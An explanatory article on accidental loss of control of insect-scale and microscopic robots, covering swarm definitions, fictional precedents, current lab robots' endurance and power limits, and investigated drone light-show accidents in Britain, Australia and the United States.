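# Accidental Loss of Control of Very Small Autonomous Robots

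## What does it mean to lose control of very small robots?

In robotics, loss of control means that the people responsible for a group of robots can no longer direct or stop them while the robots are still active. For robots the size of a bee or smaller, the subject is almost entirely forecasting. Engineers have flown machines lighter than a gram in laboratories, and some hope to release them in large numbers one day, but nobody has yet recorded losing control of a group of them.

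Suppose a grower buys ten thousand pollinating robots, each weighing a tenth of a gram, and releases them over an orchard on a spring morning. Together they weigh one kilogram. The robots find blossom by its colour, keep clear of one another and return to charging trays at dusk. At noon the wind picks up and the grower orders the robots back, but none responds, and nobody on the ground can see where they have gone.

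How bad this is depends on whether the robots are still working, which the grower does not know. Their batteries may have run down, leaving a kilogram of litter in the grass. Or they may be working normally and drifting downwind from flower to flower, where no commands can reach them. In that case, the grower has lost control of them.

A lost link is the loss of the radio connection between a robot and its operator. A failsafe is a behaviour that starts automatically after a fault, such as landing, hovering or flying home. Recall means bringing released robots back, or making them stop where people can collect them. Autonomy is a robot's capacity to choose its next action without an operator, and it comes in degrees. A highly autonomous robot can keep working after a lost link, which is useful unless the link was the only way to stop it.

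### Sizes, fleets and swarms

The familiar small drone is about as big as a hand. *Invisible Systems, Visible Consequences*, Bluth's review of tiny drones and their military uses, puts the wingspan of micro air vehicles at around 15 centimetres. Insect-scale robots, which include the grower's pollinators, weigh from a few milligrams to a few grams. Microscopic robots measure less than a millimetre, at or below the limit of what the naked eye can see. Proposed medical robots of that size would move through fluids, not air.

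Bluth argues that below a gram the main worry shifts from the force of a collision to detecting the robot, tracing its owner and getting it back. That seems right for a single robot, but it is harder to judge for ten thousand, which are certainly harder to collect. If the pollinators were spread over one hectare, there would be about one per square metre, and a patient team might gather most of them. If the wind scattered them over ten square kilometres, there would be one insect-sized robot per thousand square metres, roughly the area of four tennis courts.

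Researchers disagree about which groups of robots count as swarms. In a drone light show, hundreds of aircraft form a bird or a flag by following paths that a computer worked out beforehand. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, report that engineers tend to call such a show a swarm, while biologists and psychologists insist that it is not. They suggest classifying a group by the process that produces its pattern rather than by the pattern itself. They would call a group a swarm if its robots coordinate by reacting to one another and to their surroundings, and a fleet if its robots fly set paths from one controller. *Robotic Swarms*, a brief from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that there is no agreed definition and adopts a broader one that includes centrally controlled groups.

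Operators lose control of a fleet and a swarm in different ways. A fleet's controller holds a plan that gives every aircraft its place, so a fault in the controller can disrupt the whole show, but the operators at least know where each machine should be. A swarm has no such plan. UNIDIR considers direct control of a swarm's individual members counterproductive and most likely impossible, so an operator has to address the group, for instance by broadcasting one command that each robot then works out how to carry out. Even when everything works, then, the grower can give the swarm only a few orders and can't direct any one robot.

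The swarm's response to those orders is partly emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions between the robots and which nobody wrote into any one of them. The pollinators follow rules about blossom and spacing. Those rules may spread them evenly through the orchard or carry the whole group over the fence to a neighbour's field of oilseed rape, and the program specifies neither outcome. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* that an emergent property is a bug in ordinary engineering, whereas the designers of a swarm want it. They also list tolerance of individual robot failures among a swarm's advantages. That tolerance can make a swarm harder to shut down, since disabling a few hundred robots may leave the others working much as before.

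### What makes an accident serious

In an accidental loss of control, the robots keep operating but nobody is in charge of them, which distinguishes it from misuse, hijacking and ordinary crashes. If the grower sends the robots to damage a rival's blossom, that is misuse, and the robots are still under control. If a stranger takes over the radio channel, the robots are under the wrong person's control. If a gust drives all ten thousand into a hedge and they stay there, they have crashed and are no longer active. Winfield and colleagues make a similar distinction in the safety questions they adopt for any proposed swarm, asking separately whether its emergent behaviour could cause physical harm and whether malicious actors could subvert that behaviour. These problems also need different remedies. Encryption may keep a hijacker out, but it doesn't help a robot whose receiver has failed. The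 categories can overlap, since a hijacker can lose control of a swarm as easily as its owner can.

Most losses of control would be minor. A serious one needs four conditions together:

- The robots stay active. Once their power is gone they are waste, perhaps unpleasant waste, but they do nothing further.
- They do not obey. If a stop command still gets through and works, the grower has had a bad hour and no more.
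- Nobody can find them or stop them in time.
- They can do harm, whether through what they carry, what they do to plants and animals, or simply where they end up.

The words "in time" tie the third condition to the first. If the pollinators fly for five minutes on a charge and cannot recharge, the grower need not find them quickly, because their batteries will run out before a search party could stop them. If they can harvest energy, from sunlight for example, the search may have to continue for more than a summer. A failsafe can also help meet one condition while making another harder to meet. For example, a robot that lands when it loses its link stops what it was doing, but an insect-sized robot is hard to find in long grass.

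Winfield and colleagues recommend that operators respond to a harmful accident with what they call a full swarm extraction, in which they take every robot out of service, investigate, and redeploy only after acting on the findings. They also ask designers to build the equipment for recovering the whole swarm before launch. This is sensible, but it works only while the robots still respond to commands or people can still collect them. Operators have lost control in the serious sense once they can no longer extract the swarm.

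Making a robot smaller makes some of the conditions easier to meet and others harder. A smaller robot is harder to see and collect, but it has less room for a battery, a receiver or anything dangerous. A hand-sized drone can carry enough to hurt someone, but people can usually see it, and it comes down when its battery is flat. A robot too small to see might escape every search but be unable to do anything. Much of the disagreement about how much to worry is over whether there is any size at which a robot meets all four conditions at once, now or in the near future.

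### Where the idea comes from

Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible*, published as a book in 1964, easily satisfies all four. A space cruiser lands on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to its sister ship, and the crew meet clouds of tiny flying machines. Lauda, one of the scientists, suggests that the machines descend from automata that arrived on a ship from another star system millions of years earlier. According to his hypothesis, the automata outlived the visitors, built new versions of themselves, and competed in a long evolutionary contest. In *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, the literary critic Hayles (2020) explains that small machines won because they ran on sunlight and a smaller body needs less energy. Each "fly" is simple, but a swarm generates electromagnetic fields powerful enough to reduce a crew member to the mental state of an infant.

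In *The Invincible*, the original loss of control was only that the owners died and their equipment kept running. The danger came later, from copying and selection, without anyone releasing a swarm. The book's page on Lem's official site, Lem.pl, describes the machines as a "spontaneously created population of microautomata". Hayles observes that Lem postulates the copying without explaining how it might work, so as a forecast the book rests on the ability that most needs explaining. Its account of swarming has held up better, since later computer simulations of fish and birds produced complex group movement from a few simple rules.

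The phrase "out of control" entered the engineering literature as a recommendation. *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control* (Brooks and Flynn, 1989) proposed exploring the planets with large numbers of cheap autonomous rovers weighing one to two kilograms. Rodney Brooks and Anita Flynn, who worked at the artificial intelligence laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, meant that the rovers would be out of the control of operators on Earth. Signals take minutes to hours to travel between Earth and the planets, so a robot that waits for instructions reacts badly to rough ground. A robot that needs no instructions can also leave much of its communications equipment behind, which they thought would make it more reliable. It would need very little computing power. The smallest robot they had built, slightly over a cubic inch in volume, used a control program of 1,300 bytes to hide in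 dark corners and move out towards noises.

They then proposed much smaller robots. Flynn had already argued in *Gnat Robots (And How They Will Change Robotics)* (1987) for replacing one large robot with millions of simple, disposable ones, and the 1989 paper describes such "gnat robots" in the milligram range, with motor, sensors and computer on a single piece of silicon. A gnat robot might hop across Mars by storing solar energy in a silicon spring and then releasing it. It would not be capable of two-way communication. If it found the chemical it was looking for, it would anchor itself and uncover a small reflector that an orbiting laser could detect. Otherwise it would keep hopping at random, perhaps for years. Nobody would retrieve it afterwards, and Brooks and Flynn compare gnat robots to ballpoint pens that people throw away when they are done.

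The design comes close to specifying three of the four conditions. The gnats stay active for years, they take no orders after release, and the orbiter can locate only those that have found something. The proposal doesn't sound like an accident because the fourth condition is harm, and a milligram hopper on Mars has nobody to harm. A year later, the newspaper column Science Musings (1990) moved the idea to a suburban garden, with a box of a million solar-powered micro-robots that look for yellow flowers and gnaw through the stalks and roots of dandelions. Such robots could also attack other yellow flowers, including those in neighbours' gardens.

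In Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* (2002), a company called Xymos is developing robots smaller than a red blood cell that work together as a flying camera for the United States Army. To improve the robots, the company builds in living bacteria so that they reproduce and evolve, and adds software that lets them learn from experience. The engineers also remove any self-limiting components and rush into desert tests, as IEEE Spectrum's *When Robots Turn Deadly* recounts. Soon a swarm is loose, hunting wildlife and multiplying. Reviewers differed on how it got out. Publishers Weekly's *Prey* describes an escape from the laboratory, while the physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in The New York Review of Books in February 2003 that one of the main characters let the swarm loose, in which case the release would not have been an accident.

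Dyson objected on physical grounds to the novel's swarm, which chases a man across open ground as fast as he can run. Drag from air or water slows smaller bodies more, and Dyson's rule of thumb was that the top speed of a swimmer or flyer is proportional to its length. For a robot the size of a red blood cell, he put a generous upper limit at a tenth of an inch per second, or about nine metres an hour. He added that the sunlight falling on so small a body could not power its movements even at perfect efficiency. He concluded that the robots would have to be as large as insects to behave like a swarm of insects. This fits his rule of thumb, since a red blood cell is about eight thousandths of a millimetre across, and scaling his limit up to a body one centimetre long gives roughly three metres per second, a jogger's pace.

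Dyson's argument rules out pursuit by invisible machines but not their spread, because wind can still carry a robot that barely moves under its own power. Brooks and Flynn had suggested using wind to scatter their gnats over Mars. The argument also doesn't rule out insect-sized robots, and in fact implies that a flying swarm becomes physically reasonable at that size. In The New York Review of Books, Dyson called the technical details of *Prey* flawed but found its central character credible, a capable and well-meaning woman who presses on with a risky technology to save her company. He took the book's danger to be the careless use of biological knowledge and considered the robots incidental. Most of the plot of both *Prey* and *The Invincible* depends on machines that make more of themselves, a fear known as grey goo.

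### No recorded case

No accident of this kind is on record with insect-scale or microscopic robots, but this is limited reassurance because hardly anyone has used the technology outdoors, so it has had few chances to go wrong there. When Winfield and colleagues completed their paper in 2024, they knew of no commercial deployment of a robot swarm of any size, only demonstrations, mostly in research projects. Similarly, UNIDIR found in 2020 that military swarm projects were in development or testing, with none said to be operational.

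So the evidence has to be indirect, and different sources bear on different conditions. Laboratory work on the smallest robots gives flight times and payloads, usually in still air and often with power or guidance from outside the robot. Accidents at drone shows are real losses of control over many aircraft at once, though the aircraft are much larger and fly set paths. Experiments and simulations in swarm engineering can show how a group behaves when some members are faulty. Land mines and deliberately introduced species provide the best records of things that stayed active long after anyone could call them back. Neither is much like a battery-powered robot, and introduced species breed, which no robot in the grower's orchard can do. Deliberate drone attacks are useful only for estimating the size of the damage, since an explosive charge causes the same injury whether someone aimed it or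 lost control of it.

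## What can the smallest robots do today, and how long could they last outside?

No laboratory is known to have built the grower's pollinator. The lightest robot to have flown for minutes on its own battery weighs about a gram, ten times the weight of the imagined pollinator, and it can't steer. The lightest flying robot with its own sensors and computer can steer, but it gets its power through a wire.

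In 2019, a four-winged robot developed by Sawyer Fuller of the University of Washington weighed 143 milligrams, about as much as a honeybee, and could lift roughly 260 milligrams more. According to IEEE Spectrum's *For Micro Robot Insects, Four Wings May Be Better Than Two*, Fuller estimated that a full set of sensors would weigh about 200 milligrams and a power system about 260, so the robot could carry either but not both. In late 2026, two groups each published a robot that carries one of the two.

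### Sensors on one robot, a battery on the other

*Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.29-gram robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that carries 244 milligrams of electronics. One sensor measures rotation and acceleration, another measures height with pulses of light, and a third measures how fast the ground moves past below. A seven-milligram microcontroller estimates the robot's position from these readings and corrects the wingbeat 480 times a second. To carry the electronics, the engineers enlarged the robot's soft artificial muscles by half, which gave 46 per cent more lift.

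Earlier MIT robots flew only in view of laboratory cameras, which tracked them for a computer elsewhere in the room. With this setup, a 2025 predecessor, four centimetres across and lighter than a paperclip, turned sharply in gusts of 1.6 metres per second and did ten somersaults in 11 seconds, according to MIT News. The newer robot does all its sensing and computing on board, but flies more gently. It hovered for ten seconds in one test and spent seven seconds moving between two points 30 centimetres apart in another.

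Infobae's November report, *El MIT crea el primer microrobot volador con sensores y computadora propios* (2026), opens with a more striking flight, in which the robot landed on a sunflower. The robot used its own sensors, but a desktop computer did the calculations and a person chose the route with a joystick. Kevin Chen, who runs the laboratory, told reporters that this was the first flying microrobot with autonomous sensing and computing. That seems right if "autonomous" means that the robot can hold a position someone else has chosen.

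The robot with the battery comes from China's National University of Defense Technology. In *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that the complete robot weighs 984 milligrams, including a 350-milligram battery. In the longest test, it rose to the laboratory ceiling and stayed there, coming down after more than four minutes in the air. In another, it climbed past ten metres. When it also had to measure and hold its height, the battery lasted only about two minutes.

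The robot's four wing drives share a single electrical signal, which saves weight but lets the operator control only how hard the wings beat. A light damper on top keeps the robot upright without any computing, and the robot rotates slowly as it hovers. Lu and colleagues also picture it taking off outdoors. It is therefore the first robot of this size that an operator could realistically lose control of outdoors, since it doesn't have to stay in the laboratory and nobody could steer it on a windy day.

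The same university developed the mosquito-sized drone that Chinese state television showed in June 2025 and presented as a reconnaissance tool. Its makers do not seem to have published its flight time, range or payload, and outsiders can check almost nothing about it. Their colleagues' published robot gives some reason for doubt, because its battery and drive circuit alone weigh 523 milligrams, while a mosquito weighs a few milligrams. A drone really that small would probably fly for only seconds or need external power, although a military laboratory may not publish its best results.

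### Smaller robots on outside power

Working robots that weigh less than a tenth of a gram don't carry their energy source. One from the University of California, Berkeley, weighs 21 milligrams and measures 9.4 millimetres across. It holds two tiny magnets, and an external magnetic field spins it fast enough to generate lift, according to Hettinga's *The tiny robot that flies on external magnetic fields*. Operators steer it by varying the field from place to place, and it can hover, change course and hit small targets. It was meant for pollination, but it flies only inside a strong, changing magnetic field, according to heise online's *World's smallest untethered flying robot is just under one centimeter tall*, so a grower would have to fill the orchard with one.

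*Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the smallest programmable robot, a swimmer built at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan. Its chip measures 210 by 340 by 50 micrometres, about a third of a millimetre on its longest side. Solar cells supply about 100 nanowatts. The memory holds only some 500 bits, so the designers packed whole actions, such as "measure the temperature" or "move for this many cycles", into single instructions. The robot swims by passing a current between electrodes. This pushes ions in the surrounding liquid, and the ions drag the liquid along.

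In one experiment, the robots found warmth without outside guidance. A robot swam in an arc if the temperature had dropped since its last reading, and turned on the spot if it had risen. The robots moved at only three to five micrometres per second, or at most 43 centimetres a day. The engineers think better circuits could make them ten times faster. Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World's Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025) gives a price of a penny each, which is what Lassiter and colleagues expect from mass production. Their own batch cost less than a dollar per robot.

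| Robot | Mass | Power | Sensing and computing | Reported running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, 2025 | Lighter than a paperclip | Wire | Outside cameras and computer | Ten somersaults in 11 seconds |
| MIT, 2026 | 1.29 g | Wire | On board | 10 seconds, or 30 with outside computing |
| National University of Defense Technology, 2026 | 0.98 g | Battery | Height only | Over 240 seconds, or about 125 holding height |
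| Berkeley, 2025 | 0.021 g | Magnetic field | None on board | As long as the field is on |
| Pennsylvania and Michigan, 2025 | About 8 micrograms, judging by volume | Light | Temperature sensor and 500 bits of memory | Months, in liquid |

### Why flight costs so much at this size

Air itself is only a small part of the problem. To hover, a machine has to push air downwards, and in the standard idealised model the least power this can take is

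P = √(W³ / 2ρA)

where W is the machine's weight, ρ is the density of air and A is the area of the disc that its wings or rotor sweep. If every dimension of the machine is halved, the weight falls to an eighth and the disc to a quarter, so the ideal power per gram actually drops by about 30 per cent. For the robot built by Lu and colleagues, taking a disc as wide as its wingspan, the formula gives roughly 10 milliwatts. The robot needs at least 400.

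Flying robots the size of insects lose much of their energy before their wings move. An ordinary electric motor loses a larger share of its energy to friction the smaller it is, so builders of these robots use materials that bend or contract under a voltage. These materials need hundreds of volts, but a small lithium battery supplies about four. Lu and colleagues' circuit raises the voltage and shapes it into a smooth wave with about 45 per cent efficiency, so more than half of the battery's output becomes heat. Small wings then lose more of the remaining energy to drag.

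The MIT robot's muscles draw 2.04 watts when it hovers, about four times as much per gram as the Chinese robot. That figure excludes losses in any circuit that might one day drive the muscles from a battery. The sensors and computer use only 120 milliwatts, so better chips would help reduce the robot's weight but could hardly change its flight time.

A robot's parts also can't always be shrunk equally, even in much bigger machines. *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026) describes an attempt to scale down every part of a robot in proportion, which failed because the motors, control board and battery could not be shrunk as much as the wings. A battery's casing also takes up a larger share of the cell as the cell gets smaller.

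By a rough energy estimate, all-day flight is still far off. A cubic millimetre of battery holds about one joule, enough to supply about 12 microwatts for a day. The Chinese robot needs around 35,000 times that much power and would use up the joule in two and a half seconds.

Its actual battery, rated at 3.7 volts and 10 milliampere-hours, stores about 133 joules. That should last five and a half minutes at 400 milliwatts, but a battery delivers less energy when drained that quickly. At the 634 milliwatts needed to hold height, the robot flies for two minutes and uses only about 80 joules. A full day of flight at 400 milliwatts would take 260 of these batteries, weighing 91 grams in total.

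Adding batteries soon stops helping, because the robot has to lift them. It can lift at most 1,850 milligrams, including its own weight. With a second battery it would weigh 1,334 milligrams, and its lift would be about 1.4 times its weight, just above the ratio of 1.3 that Hsiao and colleagues consider necessary for accurate flying. A third battery would bring the ratio well below 1.3. By these figures, the grower might get about eight minutes of flight from this design, and would need a better battery or a more efficient robot for longer flights.

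### Radio and navigation

Lu and colleagues say that the laboratory ceiling and the range of the Bluetooth link limited their altitude record. A robot this light has little power to spare for a transmitter, and a robot much smaller than a few centimetres has no room for an efficient antenna at Bluetooth's wavelength of about 12 centimetres. The microscopic robot doesn't use radio. It receives its program as flashes of light and sends information back by wriggling in a pattern that a camera can decode.

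Saving energy helps a robot last longer but makes it harder to recall by radio. A Bluetooth receiver typically draws milliwatts while listening, so a robot running on 12 microwatts would have to keep it switched off almost all the time. A stop command would then reach the robot only if it arrived while the receiver was on.

The robots also could not find their own way home. The MIT robot estimates its position by adding up its movements, so its errors accumulate. Hsiao and colleagues report that its position estimate drifts by about half a centimetre per second, which would come to a little over a metre in a four-minute flight. The drift in orientation, about 1.2 degrees per second, is a bigger problem. If that rate held, the robot's heading would be off by 90 degrees after 75 seconds, and a command to fly back the way it came would send it sideways. These measurements come from flights a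 few centimetres above a laboratory floor, and the sideways error grew by about an eighth when the robot hovered at ten centimetres instead of five.

A camera or a satellite positioning receiver would correct the drift, but would add weight and use power. The Chinese robot has neither, and its height sensor stops working above two metres. The most agile flights at this scale still rely on outside sensors such as tracking cameras, according to *Towards insect-like distributed proprioception in actuators and appendages* (2026), which proposes building sensors into the wing hinges and muscles. These would detect how the wings are moving and whether they have hit something, but not where the robot is.

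### Staying outside without flying all day

Sunlight could keep a robot running long after its first charge runs out. It also suits small machines better than batteries do. Halving every dimension of a robot cuts the surface that catches light to a quarter but the weight to an eighth, so each gram gets twice as much sunlight.

The best demonstration so far is CoulombFly, a 4.21-gram rotorcraft from Beihang University in Beijing. Shen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Sunlight-powered sustained flight of an ultralight micro aerial vehicle*, built it because flyers under ten grams generally stay up for no more than ten minutes. According to New Atlas, two small solar panels produce about 4.5 volts, and a chain of circuits raises this to around 9,000. The high voltage powers a motor that uses electrostatic attraction instead of magnets and coils to turn a ten-centimetre propeller. The propulsion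 system lifts 30.7 grams per watt, compared with about nine for the bare wings of the Chinese flapping robot.

CoulombFly flew for an hour in its endurance test with no loss of performance, according to Nature Asia. Headlines about it flying forever overstated this result. According to heise online's *CoulombFly*, the machine cannot steer, flew along vertical guide rails, and is disrupted by changes in brightness. Humidity is another problem, because the motor runs at thousands of volts. The team has shown that natural sunlight can keep a four-gram machine in the air, which is a real advance, but it would fall when a cloud passed and be carried away by a breeze.

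Nobody has done the same with a flyer under a gram. A 259-milligram Harvard robot came closest in 2019, when it flew on power from its own solar cells. *Habitat‐Specific Design Strategies for Untethered Soft Robots* calls this the first sustained untethered flight at insect scale, but notes that it required light about three times as intense as sunlight. Lu and colleagues describe the flight as brief.

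But a robot could persist without flying continuously if it landed to recharge between flights. Suppose the Chinese robot carried one square centimetre of solar cell that converted a tenth of the sunlight, roughly what Lassiter and colleagues measured in their silicon. In full sun, it would collect about 10 milliwatts and fill its battery in 3.7 hours. Ignoring the cell's weight, the robot could make two flights of about four minutes each on a clear summer's day. Brooks and Flynn proposed a similar hopping gnat for Mars, with a silicon spring instead of a battery.

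The robot might sleep between flights. At 12 microwatts, its battery would last more than four months without sun, ignoring self-discharge. Energy therefore limits flying time far more than waiting time, so a grower who sees no movement after ten minutes can't conclude that the robots have stopped for good.

The microscopic robot can go dormant without a battery. It stops in the dark and restarts when the light exceeds about 200 watts per square metre, a fraction of full sunlight. Lassiter and colleagues kept theirs in refrigerated water, away from light, and could still reprogram them after several months. When a robot restarts, however, it begins a default routine of moving back and forth and then pausing for about ten seconds. This suggests that the first night in a pond would erase a lost robot's task. It would start moving again in the morning, but only in the default routine, and the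 water would carry it much further than its electrodes could.

Some devices persist without propulsion. In 2022, engineers at the University of Washington described sensors modelled on dandelion seeds. They weigh about 30 milligrams, can drift about 100 metres on a moderate breeze, and run on sunlight where they land. They have no battery, so they stop at night. They are barely robots, since they make no decisions about where to go. Still, anyone who scatters a thousand of them has no way to recall them, and this counts as littering rather than a serious accident only because the sensors do nothing except measure and transmit.

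In 2025, a team led from Harvard demonstrated a light-driven flyer, a thin, perforated sheet about a centimetre wide. Light warms one side more than the other, and in very thin air the gas molecules leaving the warmer side give the sheet a small upward push. At the pressures found tens of kilometres up, this push can support the sheet's weight in light weaker than full sunlight. Such a device has no battery or fuel to run out, so it could stay aloft over a wide area, at least in daylight, but it could not keep flying near the ground, where the push is far too small.

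### The noon wind over the orchard

How far a lost robot travels depends on its endurance and the wind. Suppose the pollinators have four minutes of battery left and can fly at 2 metres per second, about three times the top speed the MIT robot has reached using its own sensors. The wind then rises to 5 metres per second, a gentle breeze.

A robot that turns straight into this wind to get home still moves backwards over the ground at 3 metres per second, and is 720 metres downwind of where it started when its battery runs out. If it flies with the wind, it covers nearly 1.7 kilometres. After t seconds, the robot is somewhere within a circle of radius 2t metres centred 5t metres downwind, which never includes the starting point. A bigger battery or better navigation software would not change this, because the robot flies more slowly than the wind.

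The grower doesn't know when each robot came down, so the search area includes the circles for every second of the flight. Together they form a wedge that opens about 24 degrees to either side of the wind direction and covers almost exactly one square kilometre. Ten thousand robots spread evenly over that area would lie about one to every hundred square metres, among whatever grows there. Robots that cannot steer, like today's Chinese machine, drift with the wind. At 5 metres per second, they would travel 1.2 kilometres in four minutes and cover the ten metres or so of proven Bluetooth range in the first two seconds.

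Real wind is less regular than this, and it is weaker near the ground and among trees, so the robots' one good option is to land as soon as the wind picks up. A robot that descends quickly might be only a few dozen metres away. However, it would then be lying in the grass, where it could wait for four months, whereas it could fly for only four minutes.

Recharging makes the wedge a much larger problem. A solar-powered robot that flew twice a day in the same wind would travel 2.4 kilometres a day, or about 17 in a week. It would need to be very sturdy to withstand rain, dew, dust and birds, and it may well wear out before it runs out of energy. Most published flights at this scale have lasted only minutes and taken place indoors.

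### Containment that nobody designed

The MIT robot can't escape because it falls if it leaves its wire. The Berkeley robot also falls if it leaves its magnetic field, as do robots that fly on a laser or radio beam if they leave the beam. The microscopic robot can't leave its liquid under its own power. Each robot is confined because it depends on something engineers couldn't yet put on board, although a designer could also keep such a dependence on purpose.

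These barriers differ in how long they are likely to last. According to New Atlas, the Berkeley team plans to add sensors that correct for gusts and to build a smaller robot that could fly in a weaker field, but the robot would still need the field. The wire looks much less permanent. In early 2025, Whalen reported in The Debrief that Chen expected to focus on sensors, batteries and computing over the next three to five years. Two of the three were flying within two years. Hsiao and colleagues estimate that a battery and its electronics would add 1 to 1.5 grams and require a robot 15 to 35 per cent larger, which sounds like a problem ordinary engineering can solve.

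It may be possible to combine the two robots of 2026. If the Chinese machine carried MIT's 244 milligrams of electronics, it would weigh 1,228 milligrams and still produce lift of about one and a half times its weight. This is only a calculation, and an optimistic one. Steering would need separate signals for the wing drives, and therefore a heavier circuit, and the extra power use would cut the flight to perhaps a minute or two. Still, the machine could on paper carry both packages, which Fuller's robot in 2019 could not have done.

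The main remaining limit on how long a free-flying robot could stay away is its battery, which lasts a few minutes. Lu and colleagues want to extend that time with denser batteries, lighter circuits and solar charging. Denser batteries and lighter circuits would let the grower's robot fly longer. Solar charging matters more for containment, because no one could predict the last flight of a robot that can recharge itself.

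## How has control of drone fleets been lost so far?

There are no escaped insect-scale robots to study, so the closest available accidents are drone light shows that went wrong. A show flies hundreds of small aircraft at once, close together and often near a crowd, with one or two pilots in charge of all of them. Investigators in Britain, Australia and the United States have reported on three such accidents, and the Australians opened an inquiry into a fourth in May 2026.

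These fleets fly set paths, though the investigators call them swarms. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes one design in detail in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025). The Newton is a 725-gram aircraft with four rotors. It flies about a metre and a half from the next aircraft and has no sensors for avoiding it. Satellite positioning alone can be off by several metres, so a stationary receiver on the ground sends corrections over a shared network to reduce the error to centimetres.

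The pilots watch the fleet on a laptop and send commands over Wi-Fi to one aircraft or to all of them. A Newton can hold its position, fly back to the launch site, or land on whatever is directly below it. The pilots can also switch off its motors, which makes it fall. Sending the whole fleet home at once is risky, because aircraft that can't detect one another are likely to collide on the way.

### Fleets that still took commands

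The mildest of the four accidents happened on 16 May 2023 at Norton St Philip, a village near Bath, where an operator was testing a display with 638 aircraft. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Uvify Ifo* (2024) reports that the launch and the animation went to plan, but that several aircraft flew out of formation as the fleet returned to its positions above the landing grid. The pilot sent an emergency hold command, and every aircraft stopped where it was. A second command sent the fleet back, and it re-formed, but the same aircraft left formation again as soon as the descent began. The batteries were by then a concern, so the pilot landed the fleet in order of altitude. Three aircraft had broken arms and several had chipped propellers. No aircraft left the geofence.

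The operator traced the problem to flat batteries in a controller that someone had left switched on in storage, and it now removes the batteries between shows. This explanation is the operator's own. The AAIB bulletin relies on a form that the pilot filled in, and it does not explain how a flat controller could pull several aircraft out of formation. The more useful finding is that one stop command reached all 638 aircraft and made them hover. This gave the pilot only a little time, because hovering drains the batteries, and the pilot had to land the fleet with the fault still present.

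The same model of aircraft, which weighs just under a kilogram and is 27 centimetres across, flew at a free holiday show beside Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has published only early findings, in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. The crew from the operator, Sky Elements, laid out 500 aircraft, and about five did not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had all 500 on the network five minutes before showtime. They then restarted the whole fleet and removed two aircraft that still showed faults, while everything else showed green.

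At a holiday drone show in Florida, nobody had sent the fleet the file containing the final flight paths. The drones rose in uneven layers, and some collided as they moved towards their first picture. Video shows many falling and one streaking towards the audience. A drone hit a boy in the face and chest. ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida* gives his age as seven and quotes his mother, who said that he needed surgery and that the drone had left its imprint on his chest. His family later described the operation as heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control*.

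According to the aircraft logs, the crew had also set up the show with a rotation of seven degrees. That moves a point 100 metres from the centre of rotation by about 12 metres, and in Orlando it put the geofence too close to the audience. The crew had also set the fence to five metres instead of the company's usual one metre. The wind was light, at six knots, so the weather was not an obvious cause.

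After the collisions, the pilot could still command the remaining aircraft but chose not to stop them. Pausing the show and recovering the fleet would have taken several steps, and the pilot judged it safer for the audience to let the animation finish. The rest of the fleet then landed normally. Letting the show continue may well have been the right decision, although the NTSB did not assess it in its preliminary findings. A stop command would have been of limited use, because aircraft had already collided and fallen before the pilot could assess what was happening.

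### Four hundred aircraft off the network

Control failed much more completely in Melbourne on 14 July 2023, when 500 Newton drones took off for a show over Victoria Harbour. The evidence is unusually good because the ATSB reconstructed the accident from security cameras, flight logs and a screen and audio recording from the control laptop.

The manufacturer's wind limit for the Newton drone is 8 metres per second. Thirteen minutes before launch, the wind at ground level measured 7. The pilot pointed out that nobody had checked the wind at the height of the show, and the copilot replied that they only had to get the fleet off the ground and over the dock. The operator's wind plan allowed for sending up a single test aircraft first, but the pilot didn't know that.

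The pilot also had reasons to hurry. The port authority had closed the harbour for only 15 minutes, so the show had to start at 18:30 or not at all. The company's new chief executive had come to watch. The pilot had spent 18 of the last 30 minutes moving the flight paths clear of a boat's mast, an unfamiliar job that needed a colleague's help by phone. When the copilot read out the last checklist item, a question about the pilot's confidence, the pilot answered "terrified". The copilot said the wind had died off, and the pilot launched.

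- **18:30:15.** The pilot started the launch. In the first 45 seconds of flight, more than 120 aircraft reported errors, mostly because the wind was pushing them out of position.
- **18:31:11.** The fleet moved off automatically towards the show area, where the wind reached 18.5 metres per second. Aircraft in the upper layers dropped into the lower ones.
- **18:31:43.** The pilot ordered the fleet to hold position but had not selected any aircraft, so the command failed. It worked five seconds later and reached every aircraft still connected.
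- **18:32:24.** The copilot had taken control of one runaway aircraft with a hand controller, and the pilot gave the order to switch off its motors.
- **18:32:30 to 18:32:50.** The laptop lost its connection to almost 400 aircraft. The copilot asked whether they could land them. The pilot replied that they were offline, so there was no way to select them for a command.
- **18:37:05.** The crew turned the Wi-Fi antennas towards the show area in the hope of reconnecting.
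- **18:40.** The last working aircraft landed. The other 427 were in the harbour.

For part of this time, the pilots had completely lost control of nearly 400 aircraft. No command could reach the aircraft, and many were presumably still in the air. This probably lasted a minute or two at most, since according to the ATSB, most of the fleet was trying to land in the water by about 18:33:30.

Much of the fleet seems to have come down while carrying out its last command, although the ATSB's summary attributes most of the descents to failsafe modes. Most aircraft were still trying to hold position, as the pilot had ordered, when the laptop lost contact with them. The manufacturer's analysis found that they descended because their motors could not both resist the wind and keep them up. A rotorcraft resists wind by leaning into it. The logs recorded motors at full power and aircraft leaning by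 as much as 53 degrees, an angle at which only about 60 per cent of the thrust points upwards. The manufacturer could not examine most of the losses directly, because it had only the laptop's records and the flight logs from aircraft that stayed out of the water.

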